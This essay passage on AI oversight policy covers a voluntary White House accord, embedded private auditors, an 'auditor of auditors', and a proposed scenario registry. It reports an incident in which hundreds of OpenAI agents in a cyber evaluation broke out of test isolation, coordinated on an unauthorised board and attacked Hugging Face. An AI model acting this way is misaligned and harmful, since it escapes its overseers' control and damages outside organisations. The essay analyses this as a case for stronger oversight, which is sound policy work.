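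The American government has preferred private oversight. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court could enforce it.

Two weeks earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period, whereas a government institute typically gets a model for a few weeks before release.

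In both cases the company grants the power and can take it back. An auditor sees what the contract allows, and a company that refuses a request risks only its reputation. This arrangement answers the objection that government regulates too much, but it makes the evaluator more dependent on the developer.

The best argument that private auditors would relieve public institutes is that they might catch problems the institutes miss. OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal OpenAI test. An institute that waits for a nearly finished model cannot prevent such an attack, but an evaluator on the premises might notice that the test is poorly isolated or that nobody is watching the agents. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to monitor companies continuously because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the company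 changes the model or its software. They propose that an audit finding lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer hold.

Private firms could also grow faster than the understaffed American institute. If they took over routine checks, public testers could focus on work that requires secret information, such as tests related to biological weapons. And a foreign government might trust a private auditor more than an institute whose official task is to promote American dominance.

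However, a government that wants to spend less on testing could argue that, under the accord, companies already pay for it. The companies' auditors also recruit from the same small group of specialists as public institutes, and can probably pay more. If the best testers move to private firms, the public institute will be less able to judge those firms' work. The public would then depend on reports owned by the companies being examined.

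Google and Meta signed the American accord but not the Paris declaration. They may prefer auditors they choose themselves, or they may have objected to something else in the declaration, but neither explanation is established.

Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard terms so that a company cannot shop around for the most lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American companies' accounts. The new body would write standards for the government to approve and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

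A public institute could support such a body by retesting a sample of the models that private auditors have cleared. Auditors would work more carefully if they knew someone might repeat their tests, and the institute's staff would keep their skills. But the institute would need guaranteed access to those models and the right to publish its results. CAISSI had neither in late 2026, so in the United States private auditing is more likely to replace public evaluation than to lighten its workload. The risk is smaller in Britain, which has a larger institute whose budget the government has just raised.

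### Do incidents lead to lasting powers?

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after years of false accounts that its auditor had approved, and Congress responded by creating the accounting board the following July. Many AI researchers expect a similar sequence in their field. Mengesha describes their view that strict measures will become politically possible only after harmful incidents or near misses, which they call warning shots.

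The attack on Hugging Face was a good candidate for a warning shot. According to METR's August investigation, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation joined the attack. The test was supposed to isolate the agents from one another, but they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files on an unauthorised board.

The political response was quick. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. The Call for Control refers to AI systems that bypass testing safeguards and gain unauthorised access to real systems. OpenAI and Hugging Face later signed the Paris Call.

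But these responses created no new legal power over developers. By early December, British ministers had still not committed to a course of action, and Australia was still considering a law on reporting incidents. The EU moved faster because its law was ready, and its AI Office requested information from developers in August. After an incident, officials can evidently use a power they already have much sooner than a legislature can grant a new one.

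However, five months is a short time. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, governments took about two years to agree on stronger International Health Regulations, which require countries to report dangerous outbreaks within a fixed time. Those governments were revising older regulations through an existing organisation, and AI has no comparable treaty. A break-in at a software platform also frightens voters less than an epidemic, so the pressure on legislatures may fade before they act.

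Mengesha warns against waiting for incidents, because institutions learn little from a crisis if they haven't planned together beforehand. He cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When players did not know where the danger threshold lay, cooperation collapsed because each player doubted that the others would contribute enough, even though they preferred the cooperative outcome. AI developers and governments are in a similar position, since they disagree about which capabilities are unacceptable and cannot tell how the others would respond.

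He therefore proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan saying what would make them act and what they would do. For example, if a scenario involved agents escaping from a test and breaking into another organisation, OpenAI would have to state in advance who would stop the agents and how soon it would warn the victim. The authority could also spot a plan that didn't match anyone else's procedures.

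The authority could reward good plans with government contracts or public computing resources. A company might also deposit a bond, which it would forfeit if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The bond would make the promise costly to break without requiring governments to agree on a single threshold. Neither measure would give an institute access to a model, though, and a company with enough private customers and chips could do without the rewards. A legislature would have to require such a company to file a plan.
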